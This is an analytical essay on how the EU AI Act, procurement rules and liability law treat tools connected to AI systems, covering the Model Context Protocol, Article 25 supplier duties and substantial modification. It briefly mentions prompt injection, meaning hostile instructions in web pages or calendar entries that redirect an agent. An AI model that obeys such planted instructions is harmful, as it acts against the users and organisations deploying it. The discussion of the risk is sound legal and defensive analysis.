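# Where the law draws the boundary of an AI system once tools are attached

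## Models, AI systems, tools and the parties who connect them

The legal boundary of an AI system separates what a law treats as part of the system from what it treats as a separate thing the system uses. Legal duties attach to the system, so a company that has to test it, document it or pay for the damage it causes needs to know where it ends. Companies now routinely connect AI systems to software that other companies make and run, such as databases, search services, mail accounts and payment systems. Each connection raises the questions of whether the outside software legally becomes part of the AI system, who is responsible for what that software does, and whether the party that connected it becomes responsible for the whole.

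An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, but people need other software to use it. An AI system is the usable product built from one or more models, including the chat window, the vendor's standing instructions and any filters or memory. The EU's AI Act and US federal rules each have their own definition of the term, which later sections discuss. A tool is software outside the model that an AI system can call to fetch information or take an action, and an integration is the connection that makes the call possible. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, usually by calling tools.

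Some tools only read data, some analyse it, and some, called action tools, change things in the outside world by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated use from download counts for about 42,000 of them. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all use. Download counts don't show how often agents call a tool, and software development accounted for 90% of the downloads. The trend still matters for the law because a mistaken payment costs somebody money at once, while a reader misled by a bad search result may notice the error.

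### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot run a tool itself, so the software around it does. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the steps, and the documentation of Cohere, another model maker, describes the same ones. With a weather service as the tool, the steps are as follows.

1. A developer supplies a description of the tool. It contains a name, an explanation of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs that the tool accepts. The surrounding software places this description in the model's input along with the user's message.
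2. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Instead of an ordinary answer, the model outputs a structured request with the name of the weather tool and the input "San Francisco".
3. The surrounding software reads the request and runs the tool, or forwards the request to the computer where the tool runs. It can also stop here to check the request against a rule or to show it to a person for approval.
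4. The tool returns its result, and the software adds that result to the model's input.
5. The model outputs either a final answer or another request. In the second case the software goes round the loop again.

The model receives a tool's description and results but not its code, so the tool supplier can rewrite everything behind the description without changing the model or the vendor's software. Descriptions and results enter the model's input as text, as the user's words do, so they can affect what the model does. A badly written description can lead the model to call the wrong tool, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page can redirect an agent that reads the page. Security researchers call this second problem prompt injection. As Stein points out, an agent can carry out such instructions only if it also has a tool to act with.

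Where the tool runs also matters. Most tool calls on Anthropic's platform go to code that the customer wrote and runs. For web search and a few other functions, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the customer only switches the function on. For editing files, running shell commands and controlling a desktop, Anthropic publishes the tool's schema and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with it, but the customer's software executes the request. The file editor would therefore fall on Anthropic's side of the system's boundary if the test were who designed the tool, but on the customer's side if the test were who runs it.

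### The Model Context Protocol

Before an AI system can call another company's tool, the software on both sides has to use the same message format. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for those messages, and Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, a plug that fits many devices. Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, to keep its governance independent of any one vendor, as the Model Context Protocol blog announced in 2025.

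The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, for example Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on the tool supplier's. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host with five servers has five clients. The protocol specifies how a client requests a server's list of tools, how it calls a tool and what format the result takes. It does not specify how the application uses the model or what the application does with the material it receives. The host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model, in which the vendor's own tools and those written by third parties appear in the same format.

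Those lists can change while the system is running, because a server may add, alter or withdraw a tool. The server can notify subscribed clients of the change, and the host typically then fetches the new list, but the Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that every notification arrives. These changes are awkward for any law that assesses a system as it stood on a particular day, since its functions may be different a week later even though neither the vendor nor the customer has changed anything.

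The Model Context Protocol does little to settle whom to trust. The tools section of its draft specification requires the host's side to treat a server's labels for its tools' behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but an application can follow the standard without offering that control.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, after a fourfold increase that year. One developer may download the same kit many times, so neither figure is a count of users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids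 this problem by counting products. It examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that 20 supported the protocol.

### Four ways to attach a tool

The call works in much the same way however the tool was added. But who chose the tool and who, if anyone, checked it beforehand can vary, and much of the later legal argument depends on those two facts.

Sometimes the vendor ships the tool with the system, as Anthropic does with web search. The vendor has then chosen the tool and can test it with the model, but someone else may own the service behind it. Stein traces one such case. An unofficial connection to Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, and during 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added a calendar tool to their assistants. Within a year, a function that users had to attach themselves had become part of the product, though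 Google still owned the calendar service.

A customer can also pick a tool from a catalogue that the vendor has approved, though approval can mean little. In the Connectors Directory, Anthropic marks some entries as Verified, which means it tested their tools for quality and compatibility and they met its policy at the time of review. Anthropic says the mark is not a security audit or a guarantee of performance. Other entries are labelled Community and by default get an automatic scan before listing. Under both labels, the outside developer controls the tools and can change them after the review. In an office, the individual employee usually does not choose the tool. On Anthropic's plans for teams and companies, an account owner adds the connector for the organisation, and members then connect with their own accounts.

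Customers do not have to use the catalogue. A customer who knows a server's web address can connect it directly as a custom connector, as Anthropic explains in its instructions, and the vendor will not have reviewed it. Custom connectors use the same technology as those in the catalogue, and a listed server can also be added by its address. Two customers may therefore have the same tool, but only one will see the vendor's mark beside it.

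Finally, the agent may find the tool while it is running. Docker, a company whose products package and run software, offers this in two forms. Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* describes a feature that lets an agent search a catalogue of outside services by keyword, enable one and use its tools in the same turn of the conversation. The user has to authorise any service that requires a login, but other services are available as soon as the agent enables them. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* describes a similar feature, which the company calls experimental and switches on by default for customers who use its toolkit. With this second feature, Docker builds and signs every server in the catalogue, and whatever the agent adds lasts for one session.

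Nobody selects the particular tool in these cases, but someone compiled the catalogue, and someone installed the feature or left it running. Docker also lets whoever configures the agent restrict it to named services or block individual ones. A legal rule that requires a human decision would have to be based on one of these earlier choices.

### The parties

Every arrangement that connects tools to an AI system involves four roles. The model maker trains the model. The system vendor builds and sells a product based on that model. The tool supplier makes or runs a connected tool, and may be anyone from a bank to a lone programmer. The customer buys and uses the system. These are practical descriptions, and each law has its own terms, such as "provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act, which do not correspond exactly to these roles.

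One firm can hold several of these roles. Suppose a small accounting office subscribes to Claude. Anthropic trained the model, sells the assistant and runs the web search, so it is the model maker, system vendor and a tool supplier. The office is the customer. Its manager adds a calendar connector from the directory, which makes the calendar company another tool supplier. An employee then writes a small server that gives the assistant access to the office's client records, and connects it by its address. The office is now a tool supplier as well as the customer.

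If the office had bought HubSpot's Breeze agents instead, the model and the product would have come from different firms, because HubSpot, which sells business software, built Breeze on OpenAI's models. The customer also builds more of the agent, by filling in templates that determine how it behaves. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see or control what the other contributed. They found that every company they studied had limited control over what happens between its agent and external tools.

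Under Recital 83 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, a business that acts in more than one role must meet the duties of all of them. The recital doesn't cover how a business comes to hold a role, and it is harder to determine whether connecting a tool is enough.

### Three kinds of law

The rules that could answer these questions come from fields of law with different purposes, which explains some of the apparent disagreements between them.

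Safety regulation applies mainly before a product reaches the market. A legislature sets requirements that a company must meet before selling the product, and an authority can act against a company that fails to meet them, even if nobody has been harmed. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is an example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July 2026, restates the Act's aim as a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, alongside support for innovation. For a regulator, the boundary of an AI system determines what a company must examine before sale and which later changes require a new examination.

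Procurement conditions bind only the parties who agree to them. A buyer as large as the US federal government can write its conditions into standard clauses and require the main contractor to pass some of them on to its subcontractors, which lawyers call a flowdown. A tool supplier that has signed nothing has no duties to the government under the contract, however much of the work its software does, so the government has to seek any remedy from the contractor.

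In a product liability claim, an injured person, who may never have bought or used the product, seeks compensation from a company that made or sold it. The claimant generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so the court examines a specific past event and its causes. Passing a safety assessment does not usually defeat such a claim, and nobody can claim compensation for a breach of safety rules that hurts no one. The law can therefore consistently treat the same tool as part of an AI system for one of these purposes but not for another.

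Under the EU AI Act, the boundary depends on the purpose and configuration that the provider assessed. Adding a tool shifts the provider's duties mainly when it takes a high-risk system beyond what was assessed or makes an ordinary system high-risk. In US federal procurement, the duties depend on whether a connected service falls under the contract's terms or handles the government's data. In product liability, responsibility depends on control over the product and the source of the defect, so a company may be liable for a tool it did not make if it built or authorised the connection.

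## The EU AI Act: what belongs to the system and who answers for it

The EU AI Act contains no rule on where an AI system ends. Article 3(1) defines what counts as an AI system, Articles 16 and 26 list the duties of companies that supply or use high-risk systems, and Article 25(4) covers tool suppliers but does not specify whether their tools are part of the system.

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment assistant on another firm's language model and sells it to employers, who use it to rank job applicants. The assistant retrieves CVs from a database, looks applicants up through a web search service, and orders background checks, which it pays for through a payment service. The Act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use, so the software company needs to know how much of this arrangement it has to assess and document.

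### What Article 3(1) tests

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines an AI system as a "machine-based" system designed to work with some degree of autonomy, which may also adapt after deployment. The system has objectives, whether stated or implied, and works out from its input how to produce outputs that serve them. Those outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can affect a physical or a virtual environment. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do not discuss connected tools, but each element is still somewhat relevant to the recruitment assistant.

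The best argument for counting a tool as part of the system comes from the words "machine-based". The Commission takes them to cover the hardware and software components that enable the system to function, and the recruitment assistant cannot rank anybody without its CV database. But the Commission also lists operating systems and networking equipment among these components, so by this test the assistant would include much of the data centre that runs it.

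Autonomy means some ability to act without human involvement. The Commission connects it with a system's ability to interact with its external environment, so a product's tools help show that it is autonomous enough to count as AI. The word "external" also suggests that whatever the tools reach is outside the system. Adaptiveness, which is optional, refers to self-learning. If the search company rewrites its ranking method, the assistant will produce different results without having learned anything, so adaptiveness does not cover the change.

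The Commission contrasts a system's objectives, which are internal to it, with its intended purpose. In its example, a corporate assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Whether the assistant fulfils that purpose also depends on the data it uses and the workflow around it. A connected data source can therefore affect whether the assistant fulfils its purpose, even if the source is not a component of the system.

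Inference separates AI from ordinary software. Under the guidelines, a database management system that sorts or filters records by set criteria is not an AI system, and neither is a standard spreadsheet. A plain CV database or a payment service that only follows fixed rules would therefore not be an AI system on its own. Either can still be part of the assistant, because a component of an AI system doesn't have to be an AI system itself. A web search service that ranks pages by machine learning is probably an AI system in its own right, with its own provider.

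The last two elements concern outputs and their effects. A tool can change what kind of output a system produces. The Commission classes a suggested candidate as a recommendation if a person will evaluate it, and as a decision if software applies it automatically. An employer who connects a mail tool that sends rejections without review has therefore turned recommendations into decisions. The Commission says the environments that a system can influence include "digital spaces, data flows, and software ecosystems". The payment service fits easily into that list, as something the assistant acts on. Similarly, the CVs and search results that tools fetch are input to the system, because Article 3(33) defines "input data" to include data that a system acquires directly and bases its output on.

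Article 3(1) is therefore a test of whether a product is AI, but a poor guide to where the product ends. Other parts of the Act are more helpful. Annex IV, which lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain, requires the provider to describe how the system interacts with hardware or software that is not part of it. So the drafters expected AI systems to use outside software and wanted providers to document that use.

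The intended purpose largely determines which tools a provider must assess. Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the software company documents its assistant as working with the CV database and the search service, it must assess the assistant with both, whoever owns them. A calendar that an employer connects later is not part of the documented configuration unless the provider planned for it.

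### Models, agents and combined systems

The Act is clearer about the minimum an AI system must contain. Recital 97 explains that AI models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The recruitment assistant therefore became an AI system when the software company gave the model a screen for recruiters, before connecting any database. Recital 97 sets no upper limit on what a system can include, so it does not help decide whether the database is a further component or something the finished system uses.

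The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission answers that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An agent typically contains such a model and has some form of interface, which makes it a system under Recital 97. The Commission gives tool calls as an example of an action that may affect an agent's environment, which is consistent with its guidelines, where the environment includes software ecosystems. However, the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, and its answer does not directly address the system's boundary.

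A model maker may also face stricter rules partly because of what its model can do with other companies' software tools. The Commission notes that a model's use of tools may be decisive when it designates a general-purpose model as having systemic risk. The maker of a designated model has extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, come closer to addressing connected software. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if they belong to a more complex system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The rule also covers interconnected and agentic AI systems, and is meant to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting up a product.

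The vendor of the recruitment assistant could split it into three AI systems, one that extracts skills from CVs, another that tidies the results and a third that produces a shortlist. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems from high-risk classification if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) explains, and the vendor might claim that exemption for the first two. Under the draft guidelines, an authority would assess the three together. The exemption would probably fail anyway, because it never applies to a system that profiles people, and recruitment systems usually do.

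The draft rule, as Arthur Cox describes it, concerns combinations of AI systems. It would not cover a plain CV database or a simple payment service, but it might cover the search service if that service uses machine learning and its results help to decide who gets an interview. Even then, the rule determines only whether the combination is high-risk. It does not make the search company responsible for the recruitment assistant. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

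### A proposed definition, and two tools to test it on

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) try to define the boundary between AI models and AI systems, which the official texts leave vague. They reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mainly rich countries, and they found that the OECD's revisions had made the ambiguity worse.

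Their proposal covers AI based on neural networks. A model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

Under the definition, adding CVs to the database clearly does not modify the model, because it changes no trained parameter. An employer who loads ten thousand of them therefore takes on no duties for the model. It is less clear whether the database is part of the system, because "additional components" has no stated limit. A database that the software company fills, indexes and ships with the assistant looks like a component, while an employer's personnel database that existed for years and serves a dozen other programs looks separate, even though the assistant may search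 both in the same way.

The payment service is even harder to call a component. It receives an instruction only after the interface has processed the model's output, it serves many other customers, and it would work the same if the assistant did not exist. Most people would put it outside the system because of ownership, control or purpose, but the proposed definition mentions none of these. The definition separates the model from everything else well enough, but it hardly makes the system's outer boundary clearer than Recital 97 does.

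Two real disputes involved similar boundaries. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, distinct from its database of numerical descriptions of faces. Sun and colleagues report that Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, and they attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone accepted or rejected the technical argument. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It found that the components they had added, not the underlying model, had elicited the behaviour. That decision supports holding a system's builder responsible for what its additions cause, but it did not concern a tool that another company ran.

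### The duties of providers and deployers

The Act places most duties on the provider, which in the example is the software company. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the assistant under its own authority. Article 16 sets out the provider's duties, largely by reference to other articles. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which Teichmann (2026) summarises in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. The table compares the main duties of each.

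| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Makes the system meet the Act's requirements, completes the conformity assessment and affixes the CE mark | Takes measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
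| Data | Controls the quality of the data for training and testing | Keeps input data relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the technical documentation | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Faults and risks | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authorities |

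A connected tool can fall under the provider's duties or the deployer's. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, so if the software company builds web search into the assistant, it must consider how the assistant will handle a false or hostile web page, even though the company cannot correct the page. An employer that connects its own personnel database controls the records in it and must keep them relevant to the assistant's purpose. The employer has no comparable control over the open web. If the provider's instructions allow only approved connectors and the employer attaches another, the employer breaches Article 26, whether or not the addition is large enough to make the employer a provider under Article 25(1).

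These duties apply only to high-risk systems. In its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. An accounting office that links a calendar to a general assistant for its own appointments does not have to complete a conformity assessment, whether or not the calendar counts as part of the AI system.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed linking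 the start to the readiness of supporting measures, but the final text sets fixed dates.

The delay arose mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirement. Until the rest appear, companies have little official detail on how to test a system that uses outside tools.

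The amendment also keeps older products outside the high-risk rules for longer. If the software company puts its assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment does not say whether a new tool counts as a significant change in design, so a vendor that adds connectors every month may not know whether its product is still exempt.

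### What the Act requires of a tool supplier

A company that only supplies a tool is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that calls it, but Article 25(4) gives it a narrower duty. In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

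The words "used or integrated" mean that the boundary question does not need to be settled here. The assistant uses the payment service, so the paragraph can apply to that service even if nobody would call it part of the assistant. The duty is to help the provider comply, and it does not make the payment company responsible for how the assistant ranks applicants.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out what such agreements might contain. A supplier could publish general information about what its tool does, marked with the version it describes. It could share test results and performance figures under a confidentiality agreement. Schnurr suggests that it share its most sensitive information, such as known security weaknesses, with a regulator or a trusted third party, though he notes that Article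 25(4) currently gives no separate legal basis for this.

He also argues that a provider may ask only for what it needs to meet a specific duty, and may ask for more when the tool has more influence on the system's risks. The search company might then have to explain how it selects results about applicants, while the payment company would have little to disclose. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article, so a tool supplier has to rely on Recital 88, which Schnurr cites for the same principle.

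Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Such a licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. A volunteer who publishes a connector on GitHub therefore does not have to negotiate with every company that builds it into a high-risk product. The exemption has several limits:

- It does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a company that releases one under an open licence still has to make the agreement.
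- A free service is not necessarily an open-source one. Schnurr points out that people often use web services without paying, but the companies behind them rarely offer them under an open-source licence.
- An open connector may lead to a closed service. If a volunteer publishes code that links an assistant to a commercial payment company, the exemption covers the volunteer's code but not the payment service behind it.
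- The exemption relieves the supplier and not the provider. The software company must still show that its assistant meets the requirements, and has no right under this paragraph to the volunteer's help. It can at least read the code, which is more than most commercial suppliers allow.

It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a small open-source model that screens documents. The duty covers suppliers of "an AI system" and "an AI model", but the exemption lists only tools, services, processes and components. The model might qualify as a component.

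Article 25 changed in July 2026. The amendment added "AI model" to the list in paragraph 4, which now mentions model makers explicitly. Schnurr, writing in June, had already read "components" in the old text as including models. If that reading is right, the addition confirms a duty that model makers already had. The amendment also set out in more detail what an original provider must hand over when another company takes its place under Article 25(2).

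The more important change is to enforcement. Article 99(4) now lists breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) among the infringements that can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. None of the amendment's recitals explains this, possibly because the change came late. A law firm's briefing on the negotiations, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the Article 25 changes among provisions that first emerged in the final talks between the EU institutions.

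It is unclear whether an authority could fine an ordinary tool supplier. The new entry refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". Article 3 defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and a company that only runs a payment service for an AI system is none of these. The maker of a general-purpose model has a weaker case against a fine, because the definition of a provider includes companies that develop such models and place them on the market. On the plain wording, an authority could fine the software company and probably the model maker, but not the payment company. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and could address this question in them.

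### Why one provider answers for the whole

Under Recital 79 of the Act, a specific person takes responsibility for placing a high-risk system on the market, even if somebody else designed or developed it. Article 3(3) similarly treats anyone who has a system developed and markets it under their own name as a provider. A software company that markets a high-risk system under its own name therefore has a provider's duties even if it wrote neither the model nor the search engine.

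Under this arrangement, an authority can order one company to correct or withdraw the product. It also puts the duty on the party that chose the purpose. A web search that returns an outdated page does little harm to someone looking for a restaurant, but it may keep a job applicant from getting an interview, and the software company decided to use search for recruitment. Some risks also exist only in the combination. Schnurr observes that several agents working together can behave in ways that none of their models would alone, so somebody has to analyse the whole.

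Teichmann offers a more general justification, arguing that duties should depend on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The principle of control gives a company more responsibility for preventing harm if it has more influence over how an AI system works, as product safety law does with manufacturers because they control the design. The principle of foreseeability places the duty on whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent the harm. Teichmann divides the market into model makers, companies that retrain models, companies that build models into products, and deployers. He has no separate category for tool suppliers, so his principles have to be extended to cover them.

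They do not all favour the same party. The search company controls its own index and ranking, but the software company controls when the assistant searches and what it does with the results. The software company can foresee that a search might confuse two applicants with the same name, while the search company may not know that recruiters use its service this way. If benefit means that those who profit should bear some of the burden, a search company that charges for each query should have some duty too. Control over the connection and foresight of the use are both reasons to hold the software company responsible as the provider, which fits the Act. The search company's control over its own service, and its profit from it, are reasons for the supplier's duty to assist in Article 25(4).

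The main objection is that the provider cannot inspect tools that others built, because the code usually stays with the supplier. According to Schnurr, several observers have concluded that providers in complex supply chains cannot meet all their duties alone. Providers may not even know all their suppliers, because a model or data source can reach them through an intermediary.

The objection is strongest for services that an agent contacts while it is running. Two companies must know of each other to make a written agreement, but a web service may be unaware that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr considers it particularly difficult for a provider to obtain an agreement from a web service that its agent calls. Article 25(4) has no exception for this case, so read literally, it still requires one.

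Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each would collect what it needs from its own suppliers and pass it along the chain. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their marketing or other conduct showed they had accepted such uses. He finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to inputs the provider has incorporated into the system.

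The proposal would make the paragraph workable and spare ordinary web companies from rules meant for high-risk AI. It would also leave providers with no right to information about some of the tools that most affect their systems, because a search service that declined to sign an agreement would have no duty to inform them. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Companies of that kind supply such services, though the paper's views are Schnurr's own.

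The provider can partly protect itself without the supplier's help. It can test how the assistant handles wrong, missing or malicious results without seeing a tool's source code. It can restrict the assistant to named services, log every call and require a person to approve payments. It can also leave a tool out. If it cannot show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements with open web search switched on, it has to sell the assistant without that feature. A tool that passes every test and then changes is harder to deal with. The provider's duty to monitor its product after sale covers the consequences, but monitoring may reveal the change only after the assistant has ranked some applicants wrongly.

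## The EU AI Act: when adding a tool makes someone the provider

The software company that built the recruitment assistant may stop being its provider. Employers, consultants and resellers often change an AI system after buying it, and some changes transfer the provider's duties to whoever makes the change. An employer that takes on these duties has to document and assess the whole system, including a model and a search service that it did not build.

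Under Article 25(1) of the Act, someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on it, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Connecting a tool is not on this list. A new tool can amount to a substantial modification or form part of a change of purpose, but many tools do neither.

### The three routes in Article 25(1)

The paragraph applies to any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party. In the European Commission's consolidated text, such a party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

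- **(a) Rebranding.** It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A staffing agency that sells the recruitment assistant as its own product is an example, even if it changes nothing else. The agency and the software company can agree in a contract to divide the duties differently.
- **(b) Substantial modification.** It substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, and the system remains high-risk afterwards.
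- **(c) Change of purpose.** It modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, which may be a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Point (b) applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so an accounting office that connects a payment tool to its ordinary assistant cannot become a provider under it, however much the tool changes what the assistant can do. Point (c) depends on the system's purpose and requires no technical change. The same office could become a provider without connecting any tool if it began using the assistant to rank job applicants.

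An original provider that modifies its own system remains the provider and may have to assess the system again, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, June 2026) explains. This paper is a companion to the one on information sharing.

A substantial modification has to be a change to the AI system, so it can matter where the system ends. It rarely matters when someone connects a new tool. Even if a mail service stays outside the recruitment assistant, connecting it changes the assistant by adding a tool description to the model's input and giving the assistant a new function. The boundary matters more when a tool supplier rewrites its own service. If the search service counts as part of the assistant, the search company has arguably modified a high-risk system and could become its provider. It seems more natural to treat the service as separate and say the company has changed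 only its own product, because the company may not know that the assistant exists.

### The questions in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The definition works as a sequence of questions:

1. Did somebody change the system after the provider placed it on the market or put it into service? A tool that the software company adds during development belongs to the product that the company assesses before sale.
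2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
3. If the provider did not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements? These cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
4. If compliance is unaffected, does the change modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?

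An unforeseen change after marketing is substantial if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes.

Suppose an employer connects a mail tool to the recruitment assistant, which is already in service, and lets the assistant send rejections without review. The software company did not foresee this change, because it assessed the assistant on the assumption that a recruiter would read each ranking. The company's human oversight measures depended on that recruiter, and nobody now sees a bad ranking before the applicant receives the rejection. The change therefore affects compliance, and the employer becomes the provider.

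A calendar tool that books interviews with applicants whom recruiters have already chosen is a closer case. It doesn't affect the ranking or the choice, but it adds the text of calendar entries to the model's input. Those entries could contain hostile instructions, so the tool might affect the assistant's robustness. If the tool can only read free slots and create bookings, the effect is probably too small to matter, but the definition doesn't specify how large an effect has to be.

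Because of the second question, the original provider has considerable influence over its customers' duties. CERRE describes the scope of the first conformity assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who will have to do any reassessment later. If the software company pays to test its assistant with twenty named connectors and documents the limits on each, employers can add any of them within those limits without becoming providers. If it assesses the assistant alone, the first employer to connect something significant may have to pay for the testing instead.

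A provider should not be able to avoid both drawbacks by writing that customers may connect any tool they like, since a conformity assessment has to deal with risks and nobody can test an unlimited range of tools. The provider could more plausibly describe a class of tools, such as read-only connections to an employer's own personnel records, with no outgoing messages unless a person approves them. The definition sets no standard for how specific the provider has to be.

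No outside body normally checks these choices in advance for a recruitment system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers of most systems in Annex III, including those for employment, assess their own products through a procedure called internal control. An employer that becomes the provider would use the same procedure, but it would still need technical evidence about a product that another company designed.

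### Reassessment and the exception for learning systems

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the modified system will be distributed further or the current deployer, such as an employer, will keep using it. The July 2026 amendment changed Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier text, so companies should check the wording in the consolidated Act.

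The paragraph makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Recital 128 in the European Commission's online text describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. An assistant that gradually adjusts its rankings to recruiters' feedback, within accuracy limits the provider has tested, fits this description. An employer who connects a mail tool has not caused the assistant to learn. Even an agent that finds and enables a service by itself, as Docker's catalogue feature allows, has gained a new function rather than changed how it carries out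 an existing one.

The exception is therefore of little use for tools. A vendor that plans to add connectors later has to rely on Article 3(23) itself, whose wording on foreseen and planned changes applies to every high-risk system. It can name the future connectors in its first assessment, test them, and block any tool whose description has changed since the test.

### Changing the purpose without changing the software

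CERRE illustrates point (c) with a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared instruction, and returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each candidate. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a purpose listed in Annex III, not because of the software that connects the tool to the chat system.

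A less deliberate use is harder to classify. In another version of the example, a company licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all its staff. The human resources department still ranks applicants by hand, but some employees ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and others ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. If a few such requests were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk AI, which would fit poorly with a law meant to match duties to risk.

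The definition of intended purpose adds to the difficulty, because Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider specifies, and an employee who types an unusual request has not specified anything on the company's behalf. A written policy telling recruiters to shortlist with the assistant would be much better evidence of a new purpose. A connection can also be evidence. If the IT department links the assistant to the database of job applicants and gives access only to recruiters, the link is hard to explain except as a decision to use the assistant for recruitment. A link to a general document store that contains some CVs is much weaker evidence.

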